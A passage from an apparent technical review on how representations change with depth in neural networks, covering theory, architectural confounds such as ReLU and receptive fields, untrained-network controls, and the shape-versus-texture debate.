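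### Why transfer might improve with depth

Yang and colleagues developed a theory of how $\alpha$ changes during training and from layer to layer. They considered red and blue squares and circles. The average representations of these four classes differ in three ways: a shape part separates squares from circles, a colour part separates red from blue, and an interaction part separates red squares and blue circles from the other two classes. Among red things, the direction from circle to square is the shape part plus the interaction part. Among blue things, it is the shape part minus the interaction part. If the parts are at right angles and $\nu$ is the squared length of the interaction part divided by that of the shape part, then

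$$\alpha = \frac{1-\nu}{1+\nu}.$$

With no interaction, $\alpha$ is 1. If the two parts are equally long, it is 0.

The theory covers deep linear networks, in which each layer multiplies its input by a matrix and there is no ReLU. Such a network can stretch the shape part and shrink the interaction part. For $L$ hidden layers, the results of Yang and colleagues imply that at the end of training layer $\ell$ has

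$$\nu_\ell = \nu_{\text{input}}^{\,1-\ell/(L+1)}\;\nu_{\text{target}}^{\,\ell/(L+1)},$$

where the targets are the outputs that the network learns to produce. Each layer therefore multiplies $\nu$ by the same factor. With three hidden layers, inputs with $\nu = 1$ and targets with $\nu = 1/16$, the factor is ½:

| | Input | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\nu$ | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
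| $\alpha$ | 0 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.88 |

Abstraction rises with depth here because the targets are more abstract than the inputs. Under the same condition, adding layers makes the last hidden layer more abstract. If we swap the inputs and the targets, the formula gives the same numbers in reverse order, so abstraction falls with depth. In this theory, depth spreads the change from input to target over more layers, but does not produce abstraction by itself.

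Yang and colleagues tested the predictions on small ResNets and 3D Shapes, a dataset of computer-generated pictures of simple objects in a room. They used pictures of red and blue cubes and spheres, in which the floor and wall colours and the object's size and orientation varied freely. The targets included some interaction, with $\nu = 0.25$ and therefore $\alpha = 0.6$. They trained networks with two, four, six and eight residual blocks, each from 20 random starting points. On average, the last layer was more abstract in deeper networks, and within the eight-block networks abstraction rose from layer to layer. The agreement is qualitative, since these networks contain ReLUs and break several of the theory's assumptions.

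The theory covers only two concepts with two values each, where all four combinations are equally common and the shape, colour and interaction parts are at right angles. It also assumes that the final readout is always the best one for the current representation, and that all layers stretch a given part by the same factor. Most importantly, its network is a stack of linear layers, which is equivalent to a single linear layer and so in general cannot merge the synonyms of the random hierarchy model. The theory describes how a network strengthens a concept that already has a direction in the input, but not how it builds a concept out of parts.

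Nonlinearity also changes the predictions. In linear networks, targets without interaction lead to perfect abstraction, whatever the input. In very wide two-layer ReLU networks, under some further assumptions, this happens only if the interaction part of the input is at most as long as the shape part. Yang and colleagues also proved that in such networks a ReLU can reduce a positive $\alpha$ but never increase it. Two studies of the same layer could therefore report different scores if one measured before the ReLU and the other after it.

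### From synthetic data to photographs

Some of the theory's predictions hold in a network trained on natural images. Yang and colleagues showed the 3D Shapes pictures to DINOv3, a large vision transformer, and found that the abstraction of shape generally increased over its 24 blocks. When they removed the nonlinear function from one block at a time, abstraction at that block's output stayed the same or improved. However, the researchers chose the two concepts and varied them independently. In photographs, concepts are often correlated, as with cows and grass, and some combinations hardly occur.

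The random hierarchy model is further from photographs. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) lists a fixed, regular tree and random rules among its simplifications. *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) relaxes the fixed tree by letting features expand into either two or three symbols. A network then has to work out which symbols belong together, and some strings can be parsed in more than one way. The researchers used the number of rules and symbols to predict how the number of examples needed would grow, and the prediction still held for convolutional networks and transformers.

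In *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data*, Tomasini and Wyart (2024) added blank symbols to the data so that the informative ones could move slightly without changing the label, as the parts of a drawing can. Convolutional networks became insensitive to these movements and to synonyms at the same number of training examples. This may explain why, on CIFAR-10, networks that are less sensitive to small, smooth distortions of the image tend to make fewer errors. Sensitivity to distortions is only a partial substitute for sensitivity to synonyms, which nobody can compute level by level for photographs without a list of which patches are interchangeable, and no such list exists.

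Cagnetta and colleagues compared their formula with CIFAR-10. If they assume three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms, the formula estimates that a network needs about 1,000 to 30,000 examples, which is comparable to what modern networks need. This is a weak test because the range is wide and the assumptions are guesses. A fourth level would multiply the estimate by another 5 to 15.

A more direct test used diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024), in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, added varying amounts of noise to ImageNet photographs and used a diffusion model to turn them back into clean images. Their theory predicts that for data with a deep hierarchy, the class changes abruptly at a certain noise level, while low-level features change gradually.

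Sclocchi and colleagues compared the original and regenerated images in each layer of ConvNeXt, a convolutional classifier. The similarity dropped sharply at the output and declined more smoothly in the early layers. Beyond the drop, the early layers were the most similar, and a regenerated jaguar might keep the paws and ears of the original dog. A hierarchy would produce these results. However, they used a layer's depth as a stand-in for the level of its features, so they assumed the link between depth and hierarchy that a test on photographs would need to establish.

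## How much of a depth trend comes from the architecture

A measure can change from layer to layer even in an untrained network. Layers differ in width and in how much of the image each unit covers, ReLU sets negative values to zero, and residual connections carry earlier content forward. Any of these can produce a trend that looks like abstraction.

### ReLU with random weights

ReLU outputs are never negative, so two representations that come out of a ReLU layer are at most 90 degrees apart, even if they pointed in opposite directions before. Jakub and Nica (2023), in *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, studied how the angle $\theta$ between two inputs changes in fully connected networks with random weights. If the layers are very wide, the angle $\theta'$ in the next layer follows from

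$$\cos\theta' = \frac{\sin\theta + (\pi-\theta)\cos\theta}{\pi}.$$

Two inputs that start at right angles move together like this:

| Layers passed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle | 90° | 71° | 60° | 53° | 43° | 29° |

If the representations keep the same length, the distance between them falls to about 36% of its original value over the ten layers. A binned estimate of mutual information, or a kernel estimate with a fixed width, could therefore show compression with depth in an untrained network. The angle between representations shrinks faster in narrow layers. For small angles, a layer of $n$ units typically shrinks the angle by about a further $1/n$, or 1% for 100 units.

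Nachum, Hazła and colleagues (2021) report in *A Johnson–Lindenstrauss Framework for Randomly Initialized CNNs* that one random convolutional layer with ReLU roughly preserves the angles between natural images, but contracts the angles between Gaussian noise inputs as much as a fully connected layer does. The size of the effect depends on the inputs, so it has to be measured on the images being studied.

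Random layers can also make labels easier to decode. In Alain and Bengio's untrained MNIST network, probe error fell from 8% to 2%, with the largest drop at the first ReLU. ImageNet was too hard for random layers to help. At the start of training, probes on every layer of Inception v3 had an error of about 100%, so training produced the nearly steady fall across layers that they found later.

### Receptive fields and pooling

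A unit in a convolutional layer depends only on a square of the input image, its receptive field. If layer $l$ has filters $k_l$ pixels wide, and $g_i$ is the number of positions that layer $i$ moves its filter at each step, the width of the square is

$$r_l = r_{l-1} + (k_l - 1)\prod_{i<l} g_i.$$

The region of the image that can affect a unit is 3 pixels wide after one 3×3 convolution and 5 after two. A pooling step that halves the feature map raises this to 6, and each later 3×3 convolution adds 4 pixels instead of 2. Part of the order from edges to objects therefore comes from the architecture, because the first layers cannot respond to a whole dog's head in a large photograph, however the network is trained.

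The same formula predicts where some probe curves flatten. In *Should You Go Deeper?*, Richter, Schöning and colleagues (2021) reasoned that a layer can add little once its input covers the whole image. They called the first such layer the border layer. In VGG-16, the first seven convolutional layers have receptive fields of 3, 5, 10, 14, 24, 32 and 40 pixels, and pooling widens the last to 44. CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide, so the border layer is the eighth. In all four VGG networks they trained on CIFAR-10, probe accuracy rose up to the border layer and then stopped improving.

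For VGG-19, the formula also gives the eighth layer, and Masarczyk and colleagues found that the network's tunnel began at the seventh. But their fully connected network had a tunnel too, so receptive fields can't be the only cause.

If receptive fields matter, enlarging the images should shift the curve, even though it adds no detail. Richter, Byttner and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 images at three sizes in *Size Matters*.

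| Image width | Where probe accuracy improves | Accuracy of the network |
|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels | Mainly the first two thirds of the layers | 84.6% |
| 224 pixels | Most evenly across the layers | 92.8% |
| 1,024 pixels | Mainly the second half | 86.8% |

They also placed the original small images at random positions on a black canvas 160 pixels wide. The curve looked like the one for 32-pixel images, but enlarging the images to fill the canvas changed it. The curve therefore depends on the size of the object in pixels rather than the size of the canvas. A larger picture of the same dog can change the layer where "dog" becomes readable, so that layer is weak evidence of how abstract the concept is.

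### Content that residual connections carry forward

In a residual network, each block adds an update to its input, so the representations at neighbouring layers are similar even if their updates are unrelated. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) uses a reference model for transformers in which every layer adds an unrelated update of the same typical size. The cosine similarity between the representations at layers $l$ and $m$ is then about $\sqrt{l/m}$, where $m$ is the later layer. It is 0.71 between layers 1 and 2, 0.95 between layers 10 and 11, and 0.99 between layers 50 and 51. Later layers therefore appear to change the representation less, even though the typical size of the updates stays the same.

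Real networks show signs of this carry-over. *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites findings that the outputs of adjacent transformer layers are almost linearly related (similarity of about 0.99) and that this relation weakens without residual connections. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) reports that in ResNets, layers are more similar after residual blocks than within them. Carry-over may also explain part of Doimo's result that 95% of an image's neighbours stayed the same from one layer of ResNet152 to the next.

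Residual connections can also create dips in a probe curve. A layer inside a block computes only a correction to the block's input, so a probe there misses the information carried by the skip connection. In an extreme case, Alain and Bengio built a network of 128 fully connected layers with one skip connection around the first half. The network learned to classify digits, but the probes showed that no useful signal passed through the first 64 layers.

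### Recovering a layer's input from its output

Spiridonov and colleagues measured how much each layer loses of its own input, using nine convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. At each position, a layer takes in a patch of numbers, $X$. The layer converts the patch into one number per output channel. A linear decoder then tries to reconstruct the patch from those numbers, giving $\hat{X}$. The researchers fitted a decoder for each layer on 40,000 patches and tested it on 8,000 patches from other images. They defined recoverability as

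$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{MSE}(X,\hat{X})}{\mathrm{Var}(X)},$$

where MSE is the mean squared error. It is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for a decoder that always guesses the average patch. Because the decoder is linear, this is closer to usable information than to mutual information.

Among layers with filters larger than 1×1, recoverability fell with depth from near 1.0 to between 0.1 and 0.4 in seven networks: AlexNet, VGG16, ResNet18, ResNet50, GoogLeNet, SqueezeNet and DenseNet121. In MobileNetV2 it fell only from 0.99 to 0.66. In EfficientNet-B0 it rose at the end, from 0.49 in the second-to-last of these layers to 0.79 in the last.

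The measure is relative to each layer's own input, so a value of 0.3 means that a linear decoder can recover 30% of the variance in what that layer received, not that 30% of the photograph is left. The data processing inequality therefore does not require recoverability to fall with depth, and a fall needs another explanation.

Spiridonov and colleagues found that a ratio they called effective compression predicted recoverability more consistently than depth did. The ratio is the number of principal components needed to capture 98% of the variance in a layer's input patches, divided by the number of output channels. Its rank correlation with recoverability was between −0.55 and −0.91, depending on the network. Depth did as well or better in networks that repeat one type of layer, with a correlation of −0.97 in VGG16. But in ResNet50 and MobileNetV2, which alternate between layers that expand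 and reduce the number of channels, depth's correlations were only −0.28 and −0.18, and neither was statistically significant. The 1×1 layers that expand the channels in ResNet50 had a recoverability of about 1.0 at every depth.

Four layers of ResNet50 make it possible to tell the two explanations apart. They are in successive blocks, and each reduces a patch of 1,152 numbers to 128.

| Block | Components for 98% of the variance, approximately | Effective compression | Recoverability |
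|---|---|---|---|
| First | 880 | 6.9 | 0.52 |
| Second | 450 | 3.5 | 0.85 |
| Third | 870 | 6.8 | 0.52 |
| Fourth | 970 | 7.6 | 0.38 |

The layers have the same shape, and depth alone would predict a steady fall. The jump in the second block, however, coincides with input patches that fill only half as many directions. This link is almost a mathematical necessity. A linear decoder that receives 128 numbers can reconstruct at most 128 independent directions, so the fewer directions the patches fill, the larger the share of their variance it can capture.

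Effective compression depends only partly on the architecture, though. The architecture fixes the number of output channels, but the number of directions in the input depends on the photographs and on what the earlier layers have learned.

### Trained weights minus random weights

To find out what training contributes, Spiridonov and colleagues replaced the weights of one layer at a time with random ones and fitted a new decoder. The layer still received its usual input from the trained layers before it. The team did this for all nine networks and four more trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100.

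On average, the trained weights made the input less recoverable than random weights did in 10 of the 13 networks. The differences were mostly small, ranging from −0.103 in AlexNet to +0.039 in the ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10. In SqueezeNet, the average combines opposite effects, since training raised recoverability by 0.167 in the layers that reduce the number of channels and lowered it by 0.130 in those with larger filters. Weights trained specifically for reconstruction made the input more recoverable than either the random or the original trained weights in nearly every layer, so the number of channels alone does not cause all of the loss.

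A random layer differs from a trained one in many ways, so the researchers copied single properties of the trained weights onto random weights. Singular vectors give the input directions a layer responds to and the output directions it maps them to. Singular values give how much the layer stretches each direction.

| Property copied from the trained layer | Usual effect on recoverability | Networks with this effect | Average effect in ResNet50 |
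|---|---|---|---|
| Singular vectors | Higher | 11 of 13 | +0.035 |
| Singular values | Lower | 13 of 13 | −0.021 |
| How often each unit is active | Lower | 13 of 13 | −0.022 |
| Scale and shift in batch normalisation | Lower | 9 of 10 | −0.019 |

In ResNet50, the overall difference in recoverability between trained and random weights was only −0.003. The single-property controls showed that training had still changed the layers, but in ways that push recoverability in opposite directions. No single property accounted for the difference in all the networks. How often units are active accounted for most of it in AlexNet and SqueezeNet, and batch normalisation did so in DenseNet121 and EfficientNet-B0.

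The trained-minus-random difference measures only the effect of a layer's own weights, because what the earlier layers learned is present in both terms. The last layer of VGG16 had a recoverability of 0.98 after training on CIFAR-10 and 0.75 after training on CIFAR-100. Random weights showed practically the same average gap between the two datasets, so the gap came from the layers' inputs. It may reflect neural collapse, since representations that vary in about ten directions, one for each CIFAR-10 class, are easy to reconstruct. If so, the subtraction removes an effect of learning.

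The difference also doesn't show whether a layer keeps more information. Spiridonov and colleagues calculated recoverability and mutual information exactly for artificial Gaussian patches, using filters from four layers of ResNet18. In two of the layers, with little added noise, the trained filters gave higher recoverability than random ones but less mutual information. This can happen because recoverability depends mostly on the directions with the largest variance, while mutual information also depends on small variations. The choice of decoder adds uncertainty too, and the researchers treat differences below about 0.01 as too small to interpret. The average difference is below that for four of the 13 networks.

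### Colour and shape in untrained networks

Probes can recover nameable properties, such as colour and shape, from a vision network before any training. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) made pictures that combined ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours independently. They trained linear probes on the upper layers of AlexNet and ResNet-50 with random weights. With seven classes (14.3% by guessing), the probes identified colour perfectly from AlexNet's last convolutional layer and from ResNet-50. They were less accurate for shape and least accurate for texture, but well above chance for both. In a second dataset, each picture showed a large letter made of small copies of another letter. Probes on the same AlexNet layer identified the large letter and the small letter each more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% by guessing.

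In the untrained AlexNet, accuracy then fell through the fully connected layers. After training on one property, such as shape, the other properties were harder to read than in the untrained network but stayed above chance, and their accuracy again fell from layer to layer. Training suppressed colour and texture, but the decline across layers was there before training, so looking only at the trained network could wrongly suggest that it had learned to discard them gradually. Hermann and Lampinen had reduced AlexNet's fully connected layers to 29 units for the first dataset, which may have contributed to the decline.

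When colour and shape both predicted the correct label, the trained networks represented colour much better than shape. When shape and texture both predicted it, they represented shape better than texture. The order was the same in the untrained networks, so a feature that is easy to decode from a trained layer may owe its prominence partly to the architecture.

### Interpretability methods on random networks

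Recent work has extended this control to other methods, mostly in language models. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. A language model describes each feature from examples, and each feature's score reflects how well the description predicts where the feature is active. In many settings, the scores were similar for trained and random networks.

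Heap and colleagues did find one depth trend that distinguished trained networks from random ones. In trained networks, each feature's activity was spread over a wider range of words or word fragments as depth increased, whereas in random ones features stayed tied to one or a few fragments. A method's average score can thus fail to distinguish trained from untrained networks even when the method reveals a depth trend that comes from training.

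Researchers can also put random weights in the analysis method instead of the network. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that probes using an autoencoder's five best features did only 3–8% worse when parts of the autoencoder were frozen at random values than when it was fully trained.

For probes, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a formal test. It repeats the measurement on $B$ randomly initialised copies of the network and calculates

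$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random copies that score at least as high}}{B+1}.$$

With 20 random copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The paper used 100 random copies of the language model BERT. Probes for whether a film review was positive did better than guessing at every layer, but they did not differ significantly from probes on the random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech differed significantly only at the middle layers. The other layers also hold information about parts of speech, but much of it is already in the input word vectors and remains after random processing.

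An untrained control can be misleading. In *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1*, Leutenegger (2026) re-examined his earlier finding that an untrained convolutional network matched activity in the visual cortex better than a trained one. He had compared the distances between images in the network with those in brain scans. In one dataset, subtracting the average response pattern cut the untrained network's advantage from 0.030 to 0.005. In another, the advantage appeared in only one of 28 ways of analysing the data. The untrained network had also kept its initial batch-normalisation settings, which do not suit real images. Spiridonov and colleagues avoided that problem by recalculating these settings for their random layers.

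### Controls for a depth trend

No single control rules out all the rival causes. Before crediting a trend to learning, researchers need several:

| Control | What it tests |
|---|---|
| The same measurement on at least 20 untrained copies, with batch normalisation recalculated | Whether the architecture and the images produce the trend by themselves |
| Random weights in one layer, with trained layers before it | Whether that layer's own weights matter |
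| Random weights with one property of the trained ones | Which change in the weights could be responsible |
| The same photographs at several sizes | Whether receptive fields determine where the curve rises or peaks |
| The same number of activations from every layer | Whether layer width affects the measure |
| Measurements at the ends of residual blocks, compared with a model of unrelated updates | Whether similarity between layers is only carry-over |
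| Training on shuffled labels | Whether the trend requires meaningful classes or only fitting the training data |

An untrained network used as a baseline must have the same architecture as the trained network. For example, estimated intrinsic dimension was nearly flat across the layers of an untrained VGG-16 but fell across those of an untrained ResNet152, so neither untrained network can serve as the baseline for a trained version of the other.

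## Why one depth trend fits many sets of features

Suppose a depth trend survives every one of these controls, so that it must come from training. It still may not show which features the layers represent. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A depth trend gives each layer a single number.
2. Layers that represent different features can have the same number.
3. The trend alone therefore cannot show which features a layer represents.

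Premise 1 is true by definition. Premise 2 could be false for some measures, so it needs support. The easiest way to provide it is to build two networks with the same curve.

### Shape or colour

In a toy dataset, each picture shows either a red square or a blue circle, and a one-bit label distinguishes the two. Shape and colour always agree, so either one determines the label. Three other properties vary independently of the label and of each other: the object's position (left or right), its size (large or small) and the background (light or dark). The 16 possible pictures are equally likely, so the input has 4 bits of entropy, one from the label and three from these nuisance properties.

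Two networks receive each property as a 0 or a 1, and each layer drops one nuisance property. One network keeps shape and ignores colour, and the other does the reverse.

| Layer | The shape network keeps | The colour network keeps | Bits about the input | Bits about the label | Accuracy of a linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Everything | Everything | 4 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | Shape, size, background | Colour, size, background | 3 | 1 | 100% |
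| 2 | Shape, background | Colour, background | 2 | 1 | 100% |
| 3 | Shape | Colour | 1 | 1 | 100% |

In all three layers, the two networks give identical activations for each of the 16 pictures, because a unit that is 1 for squares is also 1 for red things. Intrinsic dimension, neighbourhood overlap, density peaks and any other measure calculated from these activations must therefore be the same for both networks.

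Many other networks have the same values in the last three columns. A network could drop the nuisances in any of six orders and lose the ignored cue at any of the three layers. With two choices of cue, that makes 36 possibilities, even if no layer mixes properties.

The two networks group pictures differently only when shape and colour conflict, as in a blue square. The shape network groups a blue square with the red squares, while the colour network groups it with the blue circles. Even if the dataset includes all 32 combinations, so that the input has 5 bits, the information about the input is still 5, 3, 2 and 1 bits across the layers of both networks. To see which feature each network keeps, we have to measure the information about shape and the information about colour separately.

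The real networks that Hermann and Lampinen trained on such data favoured colour. In two layers of AlexNet, shape became harder to decode than before training, although it predicted the label perfectly. In some of their other experiments, which used strings of bits instead of pictures, networks suppressed a feature in favour of one that was easier to extract but predicted the label less well. The depth trend doesn't show which features a network keeps, and we can't safely infer this from which feature is most useful for the task.

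The analyst also has to think of rival features that could explain the same response. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) points out that an analyst who leaves out colour can mistake a response to colour for a response to ripeness.

### What each measure ignores

Better pictures solve only part of the problem, because every measure ignores some differences between layers. For example, a layer might have one unit for shape (1 for squares, −1 for circles) and one for colour (1 for red, −1 for blue), with all four combinations equally common. The table shows what happens when we change this layer in three ways.

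| Layer | Bits about shape and colour together | Bits about shape that a linear probe can extract | Nearest neighbours of a red square | Does a unit match shape? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 1 | Blue square, red circle | Yes |
| Rotated by 45 degrees | 2 | 1 | Blue square, red circle | No |
| Colour unit divided by 10 | 2 | 1 | Blue square | Yes |
| Shape unit replaced by the product of the two units | 2 | 0 | Red circle, blue circle | No |

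Mutual information is the same in all four rows. *Beyond Normal* (2023) proves that it doesn't change under any continuous map that sends different points to different points. In the last row, multiplying the product by the colour unit recovers the shape, so no information is lost, but shape is now an XOR of those two units, which a linear probe cannot read.

The information bottleneck score is built from mutual information and likewise doesn't measure how simple a rule can recover the class. *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2018) constructs pairs of networks with equal scores. In one network of each pair, a threshold at ½ gives the class, while the other needs a more complicated rule.

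Applying an invertible linear map to the activations does not change how well an unrestricted linear probe can perform. If a matrix $A$ changes the activations from $h$ to $Ah$, a probe with weights $WA^{-1}$ gives the same scores, because $WA^{-1}Ah = Wh$. A penalty on large weights can change the probe's performance, since the new weights may be larger. For example, if the colour unit is divided by 10, a probe for colour needs a weight ten times as large to give the same scores.

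Measures based on distance are unaffected by rotation but not by stretching. Neighbourhood overlap changes when the colour unit shrinks, because blue squares move closer to red squares. Intrinsic dimension can also stay the same when pictures swap places. In the last row, the four points are again the corners of a square of the same size, so any measure of the cloud's shape is unchanged, although the neighbours are different. Binned estimates of mutual information also depend on distances, but a rotation can change them because their bins lie along the units' axes.

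Researchers disagree about which differences a measure ought to ignore. For comparing two layers, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, preferred measures that ignore rotations and overall scale but respond to stretching. One reason to ignore all invertible linear maps, including stretching, is that the next layer can undo them by adjusting its weights. But Kornblith and colleagues proved that a measure that ignores them all is useless in wide layers. If the activations for $n$ images are linearly independent, which requires at least $n$ units, the measure gives the same result whatever the activations are. They also noted that stretching a representation changes how a network learns from it, while rotating it need not.

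The theorem has a counterpart for linear probes. When a layer has as many independent directions as there are training images, a probe can fit any labels on those images, so only its accuracy on other images is informative.

### Concepts in single units

The search for a matching unit is the only column in the table that detects the rotation. Network Dissection does this search on a large scale. Bau and colleagues used it to find units that respond to colours, textures, parts and objects.

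For each unit, the method sets a threshold that the activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all images. It enlarges the unit's activation map to the size of the image and marks the region $M$ above the threshold. It then compares this region with the region $L$ that people have labelled with a concept, such as "wheel":

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap L|}{|M \cup L|}.$$

The sums run over the whole dataset. A unit counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score is above 0.04. This threshold is lenient: two regions of equal size reach it when they share about 8% of their area. Bau and colleagues found that other thresholds changed the counts but not the ranking of the networks.

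A layer's score is the number of different concepts it has detectors for. The names of those concepts show the shift from colours and textures to objects and parts, but the score does not. A layer with detectors for ten colours and a layer with detectors for ten objects would both score 10.

People could also interpret a larger share of the units in later layers. In an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, human raters agreed with an existing description for 59% of the units in the first convolutional layer, 49% in the second, and 64%, 67% and 76% in the next three. This depth trend alone would not show what the units detect.

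In the rotation test, the number of distinct concepts found in individual units of the fifth layer fell by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller drops. If concepts lay along most directions, any set of axes would reveal about as many. The large drop therefore supports the other explanation for interpretable units, that training aligns concepts with units. Rotation did not hurt classification, because a network $g$ that reads the original activations $f(x)$ can read the rotated ones, $Qf(x)$, by applying the reverse rotation first.

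The number of detectors also varied among trained networks with nearly the same accuracy. Adding batch normalisation reduced the number considerably, though accuracy was 50.5% with it and 50.0% without it. Tripling the width of the fifth layer to 768 units and making some changes to the layers after it produced many more detectors and lowered accuracy by half a percentage point.

Concepts may line up with units because ReLU acts on each unit separately, so the network's computation treats the axes differently from other directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls such axes a privileged basis, but notes that features often don't align with them. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) finds that the axes of separately trained image networks match better than chance, even across architectures and datasets. However, *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023)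 concludes that networks can reach the same accuracy without sharing a particular basis. For language models, *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) reports that single axes carry information that a rotation would destroy, but that some rotations align the models better than their own axes do.

### Texture and shape

In ordinary photographs, cat shapes come with cat fur, just as squares came with red in the toy dataset. A network that recognised cats by their fur could therefore have the same probe curve as one that recognised them by their outlines. The curve alone may not show whether late layers recognise objects by shape, as they do in the usual picture of edges, parts and objects.

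Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They showed 1,280 of these pictures to people and to networks trained on ImageNet. They counted how many answers matched the shape, out of those that matched either the shape or the texture.

| Observer | Answers that matched the shape |
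|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

Geirhos and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet, in which every photograph has the texture of a randomly chosen painting. Its share of shape answers was 81%, so the same architecture can rely mainly on either shape or texture. A third ResNet-50, trained on both datasets and then fine-tuned on ordinary ImageNet, recognised 76.7% of ordinary photographs, compared with 76.1% for the standard network.

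Later studies dispute how far the experiment measures a preference for texture. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, object that many of the pictures are hard to recognise. When convolutional networks could choose from all their classes, they identified the shape in only 4% of cases and the texture in 21%. The score also does not show how well a network recognises either cue, so a network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that identifies 80% and 20%.

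The background also affects shape scores, because the conflicting texture covers the whole image. According to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), removing the texture from the background raised the shape scores of ordinary networks as much as training on stylised images did.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, removed one cue at a time from images instead of setting two cues against each other. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, and 83% when they cut the image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the overall shape. With a 6 by 6 grid, which also breaks up local shapes, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. Burgert and colleagues concluded that these networks rely mainly on local shape.

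However, the smoothing was weaker than the finer shuffle. In their check with nearly the same settings, smoothing left about 52% of the texture by their measure, while the finer shuffle left only 18% of the shape. The network might have lost more accuracy if the smoothing had been as thorough. The coarse shuffle is better evidence, and it fits Geirhos and colleagues' view that the overall outline matters little to these networks. The dispute is mostly about whether the local patterns the networks use should count as texture or shape.

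These experiments test a network's answers. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, estimated shape and texture in each part of a ResNet-50. They compared two versions of one photograph with different textures, which share only shape, and two different photographs with the same texture. If a unit's activations have a correlation $\rho$ across many such pairs, and if they follow a normal distribution, their mutual information is at least

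$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1-\rho^2).$$

A correlation of 0.5 corresponds to 0.2 bits, and a correlation of 0.9 to 1.2 bits. Islam and colleagues added up the correlations over all units, converted the totals into shares of the layer, and assigned the remainder to everything else.

| Stage of ResNet-50 | Shape, ImageNet | Texture, ImageNet | Shape, Stylized-ImageNet | Texture, Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
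| 1 | 12.5% | 42.2% | 12.5% | 42.2% |
| 2 | 14.1% | 40.2% | 14.1% | 40.6% |
| 3 | 14.6% | 39.5% | 14.8% | 39.5% |
| 4 | 15.3% | 37.9% | 17.7% | 34.7% |
| 5 | 17.0% | 33.8% | 26.2% | 23.3% |

The shape measure rises and the texture measure falls with depth in both networks, even though their outputs were nearly opposite for pictures whose shape and texture conflict. The direction of the trend therefore doesn't show which cue determines a network's output. The size of the change in the last two stages does differ between the networks, so it can help compare them.

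The percentages are not counts of units that someone has identified as shape units. The shares for shape, texture and the remainder must also add up to 100%, so a gain for texture tends to lower the share of shape even if no unit responds less to shape. Oliveira, Marques and Oliveira (2023), in *Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision*, found a strong negative correlation between the numbers of shape and texture units across many architectures and interpreted it as competition. With shares calculated this way, part of that correlation would be automatic.

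Islam and colleagues also trained a small convolutional layer to draw the object's silhouette from each stage. The average overlap with the true regions rose from 45% at stage 1 to 60% at stage 3 and 71% at stages 4 and 5. When the layer also had to name the class of every pixel, the overlap was 5% at stage 1, 11% at stage 3, 34% at stage 4 and 51% at stage 5. Silhouettes can thus be read out well before classes can. But the last stage of an untrained ResNet-50 reached 48% for silhouettes, so the 45% at stage 1 is not evidence that the network has learned shape there.

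Zeman, Ritchie and colleagues (2020), in *Orthogonal Representations of Object Shape and Category in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, used two sets of pictures in which shape and category vary independently. In every network they tested, category information was separate from shape information and peaked in the last fully connected layer. Their curve supports a more specific conclusion than an ordinary probe curve does, because shape can't explain the category information in these pictures. Other features, such as texture, could still explain it unless the pictures control for those too.

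### Features that take up more variance

A geometric measure can also favour one feature over another when the network uses both. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report two independent features of a string of 32 bits. The easy feature was the value of one bit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other bits was odd. The networks learned to report both perfectly on new strings.

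Lampinen and colleagues then calculated how much of the variance in the last hidden layer each feature explained. To do this, they predicted each unit's activation from the feature's value alone and compared the remaining error with the total variance. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy feature explains over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%.

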